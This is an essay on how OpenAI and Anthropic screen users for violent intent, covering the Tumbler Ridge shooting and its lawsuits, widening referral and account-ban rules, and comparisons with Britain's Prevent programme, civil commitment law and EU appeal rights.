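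OpenAI banned the account and did not call the police. The company said it referred users only if they posed an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and that it had found no credible or imminent planning (The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*). It told a Vancouver radio station that it kept the threshold high because reporting too many people raises privacy concerns and causes distress, for instance when police turn up unannounced at someone's home (Seek Your Sounds' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*).

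Van Rootselaar also used a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who come back, but the company learned of this account only after the shooting, when her name became public.

According to the police, Van Rootselaar, then 18, shot her mother and stepbrother at home on February 10, 2026. She then killed an educational assistant and five students aged 12 and 13 at her former school, and then herself. The next day, OpenAI staff met British Columbia government officials at a meeting planned before the attack. The province says OpenAI's staff did not mention her account at the meeting, and that the company asked for a police contact a day later.

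Other organizations had also seen warning signs. The police had dealt with Van Rootselaar before over her mental health. The gaming company Roblox had banned her account in connection with a game about a shooting spree, and she had posted elsewhere about psychotic breaks and mass shooters. Nobody can say whether a call to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the killings. The police might have connected these signs, or they might have visited a teenager they already knew and found no grounds to act.

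On February 26, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for AI that the company had since changed its criteria and would report the same account if it discovered it today (O'Leary, 2026). She promised a direct line to Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the automated system's thresholds. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a letter apologizing to the town for not alerting the police.

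### What the lawsuits allege

Relatives and victims filed seven lawsuits in April. In September, people who had been in the school filed about 30 more, and British Columbia also sued. No court has yet decided whether their claims are true.

The central allegation is that OpenAI's safety staff recommended calling the police and the company's leaders overruled them. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports that the province, citing whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, includes Altman among those leaders. The suits from people in the school instead attribute the decision to Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision (The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler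 Ridge mass shooting* (2026)).

The two sides also describe the flag differently. OpenAI says it identified the account for "furtherance of violent activities". The plaintiffs say the automated system flagged it for "gun violence activity and attack planning". If the plaintiffs are right, OpenAI will need to explain why its reviewers disagreed with the "attack planning" label. The reviewers may have had good reasons, since a detector can easily misclassify a violent story as a plan.

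OpenAI asked the court in September to dismiss the cases, arguing that they belonged in British Columbia. On December 7 it also argued that it had no duty to warn anyone. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch report, the company told the court that it does not have the special duty a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. It added that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those figures suggest that the model was often cautious with her and that OpenAI had a long record of alarming requests, although the totals don't show how many came before the ban or concerned violence.

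The psychotherapist's duty comes from a California case. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist in this position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

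Many states followed California in imposing a duty to warn, and the results suggest caution in extending it to AI companies. In *Doing Their Duty*, the economist Griffin Edwards (2014) compared homicide rates across states and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn raised them by about 5%. Patients may have stopped confiding in therapists, or therapists may have avoided patients who seemed dangerous. The estimate depends on comparing states that differ in other ways, but users could plausibly stop confiding in chatbots too. A user who expects OpenAI to call the police can discuss violent thoughts with an open-weight model on a home computer, where nobody will notice the danger, refuse to continue or recommend help.

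### How the rules widened

OpenAI now has several categories of potentially violent user, with different consequences.

| When | Whom the rule covers | What OpenAI does |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Users who pose an imminent and credible risk of serious harm to others | Tells the police |
| By February 2026 | Also users who may pose such a risk but haven't discussed a target, means or timing | Tells the police |
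| May 2026 | Users whose earlier conversations suggested a danger to themselves or others | Answers later requests more cautiously |
| July 2026 | Teenagers who lose their accounts over violence | Alerts parents with linked accounts |
| Announced October 2026 | Users whose recent chats show "warning signs" | Answers more cautiously |
| Announced October 2026 | Users who seem to be fixating on violence | Ends the chat, and may pause the account if this happens repeatedly |

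OpenAI publicly explained the police criteria on April 28, in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). O'Leary's letter had described the same flexible criteria two months earlier and dated the work behind them to "several months ago". OpenAI may therefore have begun to loosen the rule before the shooting, in which case the attack cannot be the only cause of the change.

The change is easy to justify because someone planning an attack has little reason to tell a chatbot when and where it will happen. But a target, a weapon and a date gave reviewers something definite to look for. Under the April wording, a case can qualify if there is a "potential risk of imminent and credible violence". A furious message about a former boss could meet that description if the reviewer takes "potential" literally, although OpenAI's other checks may exclude it.

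OpenAI's automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff then review it in context. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on. A small share of cases gets a more detailed investigation, in which staff assess the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk.

### Notes that follow the user

In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries". If a conversation suggests a serious danger, a model trained for the task writes a short factual note about it. ChatGPT can use the note in later conversations. For example, it may give a more guarded answer to a question about a school's opening hours if the same person recently wrote about hating everyone there. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited, unspecified time and uses them only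 when a serious safety concern arises.

In OpenAI's tests, the notes and related training improved safe responses by 52% in cases of possible harm to others that developed across several conversations, and by 16% in cases within one long conversation. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so readers can't tell how often the model still fails. The company designed all of these conversations to resemble dangerous situations, so the tests didn't measure how often the model becomes suspicious of harmless users.

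OpenAI also checked ordinary chats and found that users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the notes. That is reassuring for most people, but it may not apply to a novelist or a worried parent who writes about violence every week. The notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. This could mean that nearly all were slightly imprecise, or that most were perfect and some were badly wrong. The difference matters greatly to the user a note describes, because ChatGPT may rely on a mistaken note in conversations that would otherwise raise no concern.

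Psychiatrists helped design this system. OpenAI consulted specialists in forensic psychology, suicide prevention and self-harm on when to create a note, how much of the past to include and how long ChatGPT should take it into account. Mental health and behavioral experts also help assess whether to refer difficult cases to the police.

Involving experts is better than leaving the decisions to engineers, but it doesn't make the judgments reliable. A clinician is more likely than an engineer to know that many people have frightening violent thoughts they will never act on, and that someone who asks for help with such thoughts is different from someone who enjoys them. But an expert who reads a transcript has less information than Harry Kozol's team, which examined offenders in person and was still wrong about most of those it called dangerous.

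### The October plan

On October 30, OpenAI announced further restrictions, which it said would start taking effect within weeks. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that the announcement doesn't define "warning signs". OpenAI says it is still working on how to recognize them reliably. Users therefore can't know what to avoid, and outsiders can't check whether OpenAI applied the rule correctly.

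The rule on ending chats covers people who seem to be fixating on violence or on the idea of seriously harming someone. People can fixate on violence without planning any. A survivor of an attack may think about violence constantly, and so may someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder who is terrified of hurting a relative. Ending the conversation could cut these people off while they are asking for support, though it could also stop ChatGPT from reinforcing an obsession that is becoming dangerous.

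Two of the October restrictions apply regardless of intent. ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, including the weapons used and how the attackers got them. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying these limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". Teenagers will also get less practical information about weapons and security systems, even if they show no sign of violent intent, and OpenAI is working to extend its stricter limits to anyone it predicts is under 18. Like Anthropic's topic classifiers, these rules don't involve accusing anyone, but a historian of school shootings will lose access through ChatGPT to information that is already public.

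### More than 200 referrals

In the October announcement, OpenAI also gave its first figure for the new system, more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. The company said these were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say how many referrals it had made in earlier quarters, which countries received them, how many concerned a specific victim or how many led to an arrest.

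Two hundred referrals is a small number for a service with hundreds of millions of users. If ChatGPT had 500 million users, that would be one referral for every 2.5 million people, so OpenAI is not reporting everyone who writes something violent to the police. But most of the referrals could still be mistakes. If 9% were correct, as in the worked example of two-stage screening, about 18 of the 200 people would have been planning violence. If half were correct, 100 would have been. Everything OpenAI has disclosed is consistent with either rate.

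OpenAI supported its claim with links to two news reports, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The police accused the farmer of telling ChatGPT, in conversations over two months, that he intended to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. OpenAI informed the FBI, which contacted the Brazilian government. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on August 13 with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

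The referral may have saved a child's life. But the man's lawyer says he is not guilty and that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The replies matter because a violent sentence means something different if the chatbot had suggested a story or a role-play. Based on the dates, he was arrested around June 20, before the quarter began, so this case is probably not among the 200.

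OpenAI publishes more about some other disclosures. In *Trust & transparency*, it reports that between January and June 2026 it received 146 government requests for the content of users' conversations, and that it sent 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material. OpenAI has promised a report on community safety every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to including the outcomes of police referrals.

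### Concept creep

Nick Haslam, a psychologist at the University of Melbourne, called the gradual widening of categories like these "concept creep." His paper *Concept Creep* (2016) traces how psychologists extended the concepts of abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice. It distinguishes vertical creep, in which a concept expands to milder cases, from horizontal creep, in which it expands to new kinds of case.

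The concept of trauma has widened in both ways. The American psychiatric manual of 1980 reserved post-traumatic stress disorder for people who had experienced an event outside the usual range of human experience. Later editions dropped that requirement, which let in more common events, and also included people who had only learned of a relative's violent death. Haslam did not think such changes were always mistakes. A wider concept of abuse can protect children whom earlier doctors ignored, though expanding the definition of mental disorder can lead people to treat ordinary unhappiness as an illness.

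OpenAI's rules have widened both vertically and horizontally. Extending them from imminent violence to fixation is vertical, because it covers people who are further from attacking anyone. Restricting teenagers who show no sign of violent intent is horizontal, because age is a different kind of reason for concern. But Haslam studied concepts that widened while keeping the same name, whereas OpenAI gave most of its wider categories milder consequences. It may end a conversation with someone it considers fixated, and perhaps suspend their account, but it doesn't automatically refer them to the police. The flexible referral criteria are closer to what Haslam described, because OpenAI kept the words "imminent and credible" and the same consequence but applied them to more people.

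### Blue dots and threatening faces

People can also widen a category without noticing. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed participants 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and asked them to decide whether each dot was blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the other, the share of blue dots was 50% for the first 200 trials, then fell in steps, reaching 6% at trial 351 and staying there.

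When blue dots became rare, the second group began calling some dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The first group's judgments stayed roughly the same. Warning participants that blue dots would become less common did not prevent the change, and neither did paying them to be consistent. When the researchers made blue dots more common, participants narrowed their category of blue.

The researchers found the same effect with judgments closer to intent screening. In one experiment, participants judged whether each of 800 computer-generated faces was threatening. As threatening faces became rarer, participants judged more neutral faces to be threatening. In another, participants decided whether to approve 240 research proposals, as members of an ethics committee would. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the borderline ones.

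A reviewer of flagged chats could drift in the same way. If ChatGPT gets better at discouraging explicit attack plans, fewer of them will reach the review queue, and an angry short story that looked mild next to a real plan may start to look alarming. The written rule could stay the same, and the reviewer might not notice that they were applying it more broadly. A detector with fixed settings won't drift like this, but it could pick up the reviewers' drift if the company retrains it on their decisions.

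Feedback can reverse the effect. Wanyi Lyu and colleagues, including Levari, repeated the dot experiment in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021). Participants who were told after each answer whether they were right became less willing to call a dot blue when blue dots were rare. Participants without feedback widened the category as before. OpenAI's reviewers are closer to the group without feedback, because they seldom learn whether a flagged person would have hurt anyone. When they do find out how a case ended, it is usually because someone they missed went on to hurt people.

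OpenAI changed its written rules deliberately, after a case in which it had done too little, so these experiments can't explain those changes. The experiments are more relevant to how its staff will interpret an undefined term like "warning signs" over the next few years.

### Prevent and the Southport attack

Britain has a longer and better-documented record of reporting people before they commit a crime. Prevent is the government's program for steering people away from terrorism. Since 2015, schools, hospitals and other public bodies have had a legal duty to take part, and a teacher who is worried about a pupil can refer the child. The police assess the referral. In more serious cases, a local panel may adopt the case and offer voluntary support, such as mentoring. These are the Home Office's figures for England and Wales in selected years.

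| Year to March | Referrals | Adopted for support | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 7,631 | 381 | 5% |
| 2019 | 5,738 | 561 | 10% |
| 2021 | 4,915 | 688 | 14% |
| 2023 | 6,817 | 645 | 9% |
| 2024 | 6,922 | 512 | 7% |

The dip in 2021 was partly due to the pandemic, when schools were closed for months. In every year shown, at least 86% of referrals did not lead to adoption. Most of those people were presumably harmless, or had problems that another service could handle better.

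In 2023 William Shawcross, a former chair of the charity regulator, concluded in an independent review that Prevent had strayed from its purpose. He found it was doing work that belonged to mental health services and recommended a stronger focus on terrorist ideology. The following year, 36% of referrals concerned people who were vulnerable in some way but showed no ideology or terrorism risk.

On July 29, 2024, 17-year-old Axel Rudakubana attacked a children's dance class in Southport, in northwest England. He killed three girls and tried to kill ten other people. Schools had referred him to Prevent three times, and officers had closed the case each time. The first referral came in December 2019, when he was 13, after he had looked up school shootings. The second came in February 2021 and concerned social media posts about the Libyan dictator Muammar Gaddafi. The third came two months later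 and concerned his reading about a terrorist attack in London.

A government review published in February 2025 found that Prevent had closed Rudakubana's case too early and given too much weight to his lack of a clear ideology. He seemed interested in many kinds of violence but not committed to any cause. David Anderson, a lawyer whom the government had appointed to examine Prevent, recommended in *Lessons for Prevent* (2025) that the program remain open to people fascinated by extreme violence, even if they had no ideology.

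Referrals reached 8,778 in the year to March 2025, 27% more than the year before and the highest number since the figures began. Officials identified no ideology in 56% of them. That category is broader than the one behind the 36% figure, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. The attack probably contributed to the rise, since it and the revelations about the closed referrals fell within that year, but its effect can't be separated from other causes using annual totals.

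Very few of the additional 1,856 people, if any, will go on to kill someone. Referring them may still have been right, because a conversation with a trained officer does much less harm than a murder, and some of them may have needed help for other reasons. But the police may keep a child's record for years, and Muslim families have long complained that teachers treat ordinary religious or political remarks as warning signs.

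Prevent also has better information than OpenAI. A teacher who refers a pupil has usually met him, can describe how he has changed and can ask him what he meant, whereas OpenAI often knows only what a user typed. If most referrals from teachers are false alarms, referrals based on transcripts are unlikely to be more accurate unless OpenAI sets a much higher threshold. Its low number of referrals suggests that it has set such a threshold so far.

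### Why misses are visible and false alarms aren't

Suppose OpenAI finds 1,000 accounts that look as worrying as Van Rootselaar's did in June 2025, and that one of the users will kill someone. If it refers none of them to the police, it makes 999 correct decisions that nobody hears about and one mistake that becomes international news. If it refers all of them, the police may prevent a murder, but the other 999 people may face questioning. Many of them will not know why the police came, and those who guess can't easily prove that they would not have hurt anyone.

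A successful referral is also hard to recognize. If the police visit a man who was going to attack his workplace and he abandons the idea, the case looks the same as a visit to a man who was never going to attack anyone. Supporters of screening can therefore count both visits as prevented attacks, and critics can call both false positives.

When screening misses an attacker, by contrast, there are identifiable victims, relatives who can sue, and a record of warnings that investigators can read in hindsight. Tumbler Ridge led to dozens of lawsuits and a public apology. Managers who remember this have a strong reason to lower the threshold, even if they believe the old one was right on average. The pressure continues past the correct level, because any threshold above zero will eventually miss someone.

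Other pressures raise the threshold. Reviewers cost money, police forces complain if a company sends them too many weak cases, and users may leave a service they think is informing on them. A false positive can also become visible, as the FBI's pursuit of Steven Hatfill did, but usually only after a public accusation against someone who has lawyers. Courts may soon change the balance for AI companies. If they find that OpenAI had a duty to warn, it and its competitors will face a large penalty for staying silent and, in most cases, a much smaller one for reporting too much.

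### Creep or correction?

The decision not to report Van Rootselaar looks like a mistake, and OpenAI says it would now decide differently. Requiring a user to reveal a target, a weapon and a date was too demanding, since it would exclude nearly everyone except attackers who were both specific and careless. Changing that requirement was overdue. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Taylor Owen and Helen Hayes go further, using the case to argue that Canada should regulate consumer chatbots by law immediately. The Next Web (2026) pointed out in April that OpenAI's changes were voluntary and that the company could reverse them at any time.

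A single missed case can show that a rule failed without showing how much wider the rule should be. To work that out, OpenAI would need to count the other accounts it banned for violence around June 2025 and find out what happened to their owners. Only the company knows how many there were. If there were 20, reporting them all would have been easy to defend. If there were 20,000, the new criteria might cover thousands of innocent people, or depend on details of her chats that OpenAI has not made public.

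The October categories are more like category creep. OpenAI had already identified, investigated and banned Van Rootselaar. More cautious answers for people with undefined warning signs would not have fixed the decision about the police, although they might have given her less help afterward. Better detection of her second account is a more direct remedy. The new categories are easier to accept because their consequences are milder, but they could also supply evidence for harsher consequences. A reviewer who sees that ChatGPT has ended five of a user's chats may judge the sixth more severely. OpenAI has suggested that it may extend methods like its safety summaries to biology and cybersecurity.

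### Checks on widening

Fixing a category's definition may help stop it from widening, but too rigid a definition can leave out dangerous people. Prevent officers who expected a terrorist to have an ideology closed the case of a boy who was interested in massacres, and a fixed rule at OpenAI would have preserved the threshold that failed in June 2025. A written definition may also not be enough, because the judgments of Levari's participants shifted even though their instructions stayed the same.

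A company could instead keep a set of old cases and mix them, unmarked, into its reviewers' work every few months. If reviewers begin to escalate stories they used to dismiss, the company will know the standard has moved. It can change the standard on purpose, but it would have to say what it changed and why. This test wouldn't show whether the original decisions were right. Checking that would take follow-up or independent reviewers with access to the chats.

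Expiry dates limit how long an old suspicion can affect someone. In 2020 the High Court in London ruled that the Metropolitan Police had unlawfully kept the records of a boy referred to Prevent at age 11, long after officers had closed his case. But a fixed expiry date can also erase a useful pattern. Rudakubana's second referral came fourteen months after his first, so a one-year limit would have hidden the first from the officer who assessed the second. Van Rootselaar attacked about eight months after her ban, so a six-month limit would have erased the record of the ban before the attack, while a one-year limit would have kept it.

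A note's expiry date could depend on how the note is used. OpenAI might stop letting it affect ChatGPT's ordinary answers after a month, and keep a record for a year that only a human investigating a new, serious flag could open. A harmless user would then regain normal service quickly, while a reviewer could still notice three separate warnings. But old records could make the new flag look worse than it is.

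Publishing error counts would do the most to correct the imbalance between visible misses and unseen false alarms. OpenAI can produce such figures. In November it estimated that a new detector for child sexual abuse material would flag 48% fewer uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). That makes each flag about twice as likely to be correct. But a reviewer can judge whether an image is illegal with more confidence than anyone can judge from a conversation whether a user will kill someone.

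For violence, OpenAI could publish the number of accounts flagged, reviewed, banned and referred to the police. It could also ask the police whether they found a weapon, a credible plan, a need for medical help or nothing of concern, and whether they charged anyone. Not every country's police would answer, and an arrest isn't proof of guilt, as the Brazilian case shows. The public could still learn from partial figures whether the 200 referrals were mostly real plots or mostly alarming fiction.

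Prevent has published its figures for years, and Shawcross drew on them to argue that the program had become too broad, but it still widened again after Southport. The figures can also mislead anyone who treats every closed referral as a false alarm. Until July 2024, Rudakubana's three referrals would have been counted that way, because officers had examined him and decided he needed no further attention. Counting errors accurately would require following a sample of closed cases for several years, which means keeping records on people the authorities have already judged harmless.

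## Appeals against commitment and against account bans

People with psychosis often deny being mentally ill, which psychiatrists call lack of insight. A healthy person committed by mistake would also deny it, so the denial alone can't show whether the diagnosis is correct. A doctor who already believes the diagnosis may still count the denial as another symptom.

The Stanford psychologist David Rosenhan published the best-known account of this problem, *On Being Sane in Insane Places* (1973). He reported that eight healthy people, including himself, went to 12 American hospitals and said they had heard voices saying words such as "empty" and "hollow". The hospitals admitted them every time, in 11 cases with a diagnosis of schizophrenia. Once admitted, the volunteers behaved normally and said the voices had stopped, but the hospitals kept them for an average of 19 days. A nurse recorded one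 volunteer's note-taking as "writing behavior". Most still had a diagnosis of schizophrenia, now "in remission", when they left.

The psychiatrist Robert Spitzer replied that doctors rarely wrote "in remission" on discharge papers. He thought their use of the phrase for these patients showed that they had noticed the patients were well. The admissions were also less surprising than they sounded, because a doctor has to take a report of hearing voices seriously.

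The journalist Susannah Cahalan raised a more serious objection in *The Great Pretender* (2019). She found Rosenhan's hospital admission records, which showed that he had described much worse symptoms than his article reported, including suicidal thoughts. She could identify only one of the other seven volunteers, and she suspected that Rosenhan had invented some or all of the rest. She also found a ninth volunteer, Harry Lando, who had liked his hospital and whom Rosenhan had left out of the results.

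Rosenhan's numbers are therefore worthless as evidence, but other researchers have found that a label can change how experts judge a person. In 1974 the psychologists Ellen Langer and Robert Abelson showed therapists a recorded interview with a man talking about his work. They told some therapists that he was a job applicant and others that he was a patient. Psychoanalytically trained therapists considered the "patient" much more disturbed, while behavior therapists rated him about the same under either label, so the effect depends partly on training. The effect also appears in hospital records, such as those of Vladimir Borisov, whose Soviet doctors treated his complaints about them as a sign of illness.

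### What commitment law requires

Courts responded by requiring the state to justify confinement. Florida kept Kenneth Donaldson in a mental hospital for nearly 15 years after his father asked a judge to commit him. Nobody had evidence that he was dangerous. A halfway house and an old friend both offered to look after him, but the hospital refused to release him, and courts turned down his petitions.

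In *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a state cannot confine a person solely because of a psychiatric diagnosis if that person isn't dangerous and can live safely alone or with willing helpers. The Court added that even a lawful confinement must end when the reason for it does, so hospitals have to keep checking whether that reason still applies.

Four years later, *Addington v. Texas* settled how strong the evidence must be. In most civil cases, one side wins if its claim is more likely true than not. The Court thought this unfair to patients, because a mistaken commitment harms the patient far more than a mistaken release harms the state. It also rejected the criminal standard, proof beyond a reasonable doubt, because psychiatry is too uncertain to meet it. It chose "clear and convincing" evidence, a standard between the two. In a 1982 survey, federal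 judges said this meant about 75% certainty on average.

The flags in the earlier example of two-stage screening were right only 9% of the time, well below that standard. Even when a court is 75% certain that a patient is "dangerous," the word may mean only a one-in-three chance of violence. The standard sets how certain the court must be, but lawmakers and courts must still decide how much risk justifies commitment.

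In *Vitek v. Jones* (1980), a case about moving a prisoner to a mental hospital, the Court held that the prisoner must get written notice, time to prepare, the evidence against him and a hearing at which he can speak and usually call witnesses. An independent person must make the decision and explain it in writing. The Court also required that the prisoner have qualified help, but the justices disagreed about whether it had to come from a lawyer. State laws generally give people facing civil commitment a lawyer and require the state to justify a commitment order again after a set period.

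Dutch courts had renewed Frits Winterwerp's psychiatric detention year after year without telling him or hearing from him. In 1979 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that he should have been heard. It also required objective medical evidence of a serious mental disorder and court review at reasonable intervals.

### Hearings in practice

A right to a hearing can offer very little protection. In *Parham v. J.R.* (1979), the Supreme Court cited studies from the 1960s and 1970s in which American commitment hearings lasted about four to nine minutes on average. A judge can't test a psychiatrist's opinion in that time. Most of those hearings predated the new rules, but even a longer hearing can be a formality if the lawyers and judge defer to the hospital.

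Mental health tribunals in England are more thorough. A judge, a psychiatrist and a third member with relevant experience hear each case, often for two hours or more. Patients get a free lawyer whatever their income. Someone detained for assessment, which can last up to 28 days, can apply during the first 14 days and should get a hearing within a week. For longer detentions, the hospital must refer the case at set intervals if the patient doesn't apply, which protects people who are too ill, frightened or discouraged to appeal.

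In recent years the tribunals have discharged roughly one in ten of the patients whose cases they heard, according to the Care Quality Commission, which monitors detention. Some of those patients may have been rightly detained at first, because a tribunal judges the patient's condition on the day of the hearing, and the patient may have recovered by then. Doctors also release many patients before their hearings. Some probably do so to avoid defending a weak case, so tribunals may prevent more unnecessary detention than their discharge rate suggests.

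Until 2001, psychiatric patients in England who appealed against detention had to persuade the tribunal that they should not be detained, so they lost if the evidence was evenly balanced. The Court of Appeal found that this violated their human rights, and the government changed the law so that the hospital has to justify the detention.

### Millions of bans

Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. Users filed 398,000 appeals in that period, and the company reversed 42,000 bans. The table compares these figures with earlier half-years.

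| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Share of bans appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold in the latest half-year, and reversals rose about 25-fold. These totals are consistent with Anthropic making more mistakes, reviewing appeals more generously or reversing a large batch of faulty bans at once.

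The figures also don't show how often Anthropic wrongly suspects people of dangerous intent. The company bans accounts for misuse, for breaking its terms of service and for signing up from countries it doesn't serve, but it doesn't say how many bans fall into each group. A Claude user in an unsupported country may have done nothing dangerous, and the ban would still be correct under the rules. In its reports for the earlier periods, Anthropic mentioned only violations of the usage policy (Anthropic, 2025; Anthropic, 2025). In January 2026, it added the terms of service and the rules on supported regions (Anthropic, 2026). Some of the later increase could therefore come from counting more kinds of ban.

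Most banned users never appeal. The 42,000 reversals equal about 0.4% of the bans, which would be the error rate only if every wrongly banned user had appealed and won. If the 10.6% success rate for appeals applied to all bans, about 1.2 million would be mistakes. The true number could be outside that range. People who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, which makes 10.6% too high for bans in general. But reviewers may also uphold mistaken bans, so the rate could instead be too low. To estimate the error rate, Anthropic would have to review a random sample of all bans, including ones nobody contested.

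The success rate is close to that of English tribunals, but the procedures are very different. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, a banned user appeals by logging in to the disabled account and filling out a form. The company's own safeguards team handles the appeal, and replies may be slower than usual. Users can still delete their accounts and export their data, although the type of violation may limit what they can export.

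A student-led campaign, No AI Lockout, describes the account ban of a paying Claude customer in California, the father of one of its members. His notice mentioned suspicious signals and the usage policy but did not say what he had done. After three to four weeks and several follow-up emails, he was told only that he had violated the policy. This is one family's version, and Anthropic may have had good evidence, but the man could not have responded to it because he did not know what it was.

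OpenAI promises even less. Its *Transparency & content moderation* says that the company "may" tell users why it acted and "may" reassess a decision on appeal. It also warns that the company may act against people who misuse the complaints process. A company needs some defense against people who file thousands of baseless complaints, but a user who lost an account without explanation could take the warning as a threat.

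### Proving your age and proving your intentions

OpenAI's age prediction is a rare case in which a user can settle whether the prediction is right. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced a model that estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18 from the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active and patterns of use over time. If the result is uncertain, ChatGPT applies its restrictions for teenagers, which reduce graphic violence and sexual role-play, among other things.

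According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an adult whom the system moves into this version gets an email and a prompt to verify their age, and can keep using the account. Persona, the identity company that OpenAI also uses for security researchers, checks a live selfie, a government ID or both. It deletes the images within seven days and tells OpenAI the result. After a successful check, OpenAI removes the restrictions and stops predicting that user's age.

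The remedy has drawbacks. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that adults resent having to give more personal details because a chatbot misjudged their age. Verification isn't available to every account, and some mobile users see the option because of a technical fault but can't use it. Adults without a camera or an accepted ID may also have trouble. But the procedure has the main features of a good appeal. The user knows the decision, knows what would disprove it, and can get the evidence from a source independent of the prediction.

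Users can prove their age with a document because a birth date is a recorded fact that doesn't change, but no document shows that someone has never intended to hurt anyone. A clean criminal record is weak evidence, since many attackers have one. A psychiatrist could examine a banned user, but clinicians are often wrong about future violence, and few people would pay for an examination to recover a chatbot account. Good behavior over several months would help a little, but a banned user can't demonstrate it on the service.

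Users can still disprove some of the facts behind a suspicion. A login record might show that someone else used the account. A penetration tester can produce a client's signed permission, and a user accused of writing a threat can show that the words came from a court document. The rest of a conversation can also change the meaning of one message. Such evidence doesn't prove what the user intended, but it removes the company's reason for suspecting them.

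Someone banned for a furious message about a former boss may have no evidence to offer, only the explanation that he was angry and did not mean it. If the company asks him to prove that he is harmless, he will lose, just as a dangerous man would. An appeal can treat him fairly only if the company has to show that his messages suggest a plan. The English reform of 2001 likewise shifted the burden of proof away from patients appealing against commitment. This rule will sometimes return an account to a dangerous person, so the company may reasonably keep refusing the most harmful requests even after it lifts a ban.

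### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users of some online services the right to be given reasons and to appeal. It sets stricter duties for some kinds of service than for others (Council of the European Union, 2022).

A hosting service, which stores information at a user's request, must give clear and specific reasons if it suspends an account because of something the user provided. These include the facts it relied on, the rule the user broke, any use of automated tools and the ways to challenge the decision.

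An online platform, such as a social network, also makes users' information available to the public. It must let users complain free of charge for at least six months, and qualified staff must supervise its decisions on those complaints. Users can also take a dispute to a certified outside body at little or no cost. That body should normally decide within 90 days, but it cannot force the company to comply.

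It is unclear which of these duties apply when a company bans someone over a private conversation with a chatbot. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores users' prompts as part of the service. They argue that custom GPTs, the versions of ChatGPT that users build and can publish, also make it an online platform, but that private prompts don't because the public can't see them. If they are right, someone banned over a private conversation can demand reasons but may have no right to the complaint system or to outside review. Other scholars doubt that ChatGPT is a hosting service, because the model writes most of the text.

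On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, such as assessing how its service affects fundamental rights. It will also have to pay for independent audits. These duties may expose a careless system of bans, but they don't give a banned user a personal right of appeal. It's also uncertain how much of ChatGPT they cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that many conversations don't involve a web search, and that it's unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function itself.

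OpenAI and Anthropic describe their duties under the EU Digital Services Act cautiously. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ordinary ChatGPT conversations but says that users may challenge "certain" decisions. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the law.

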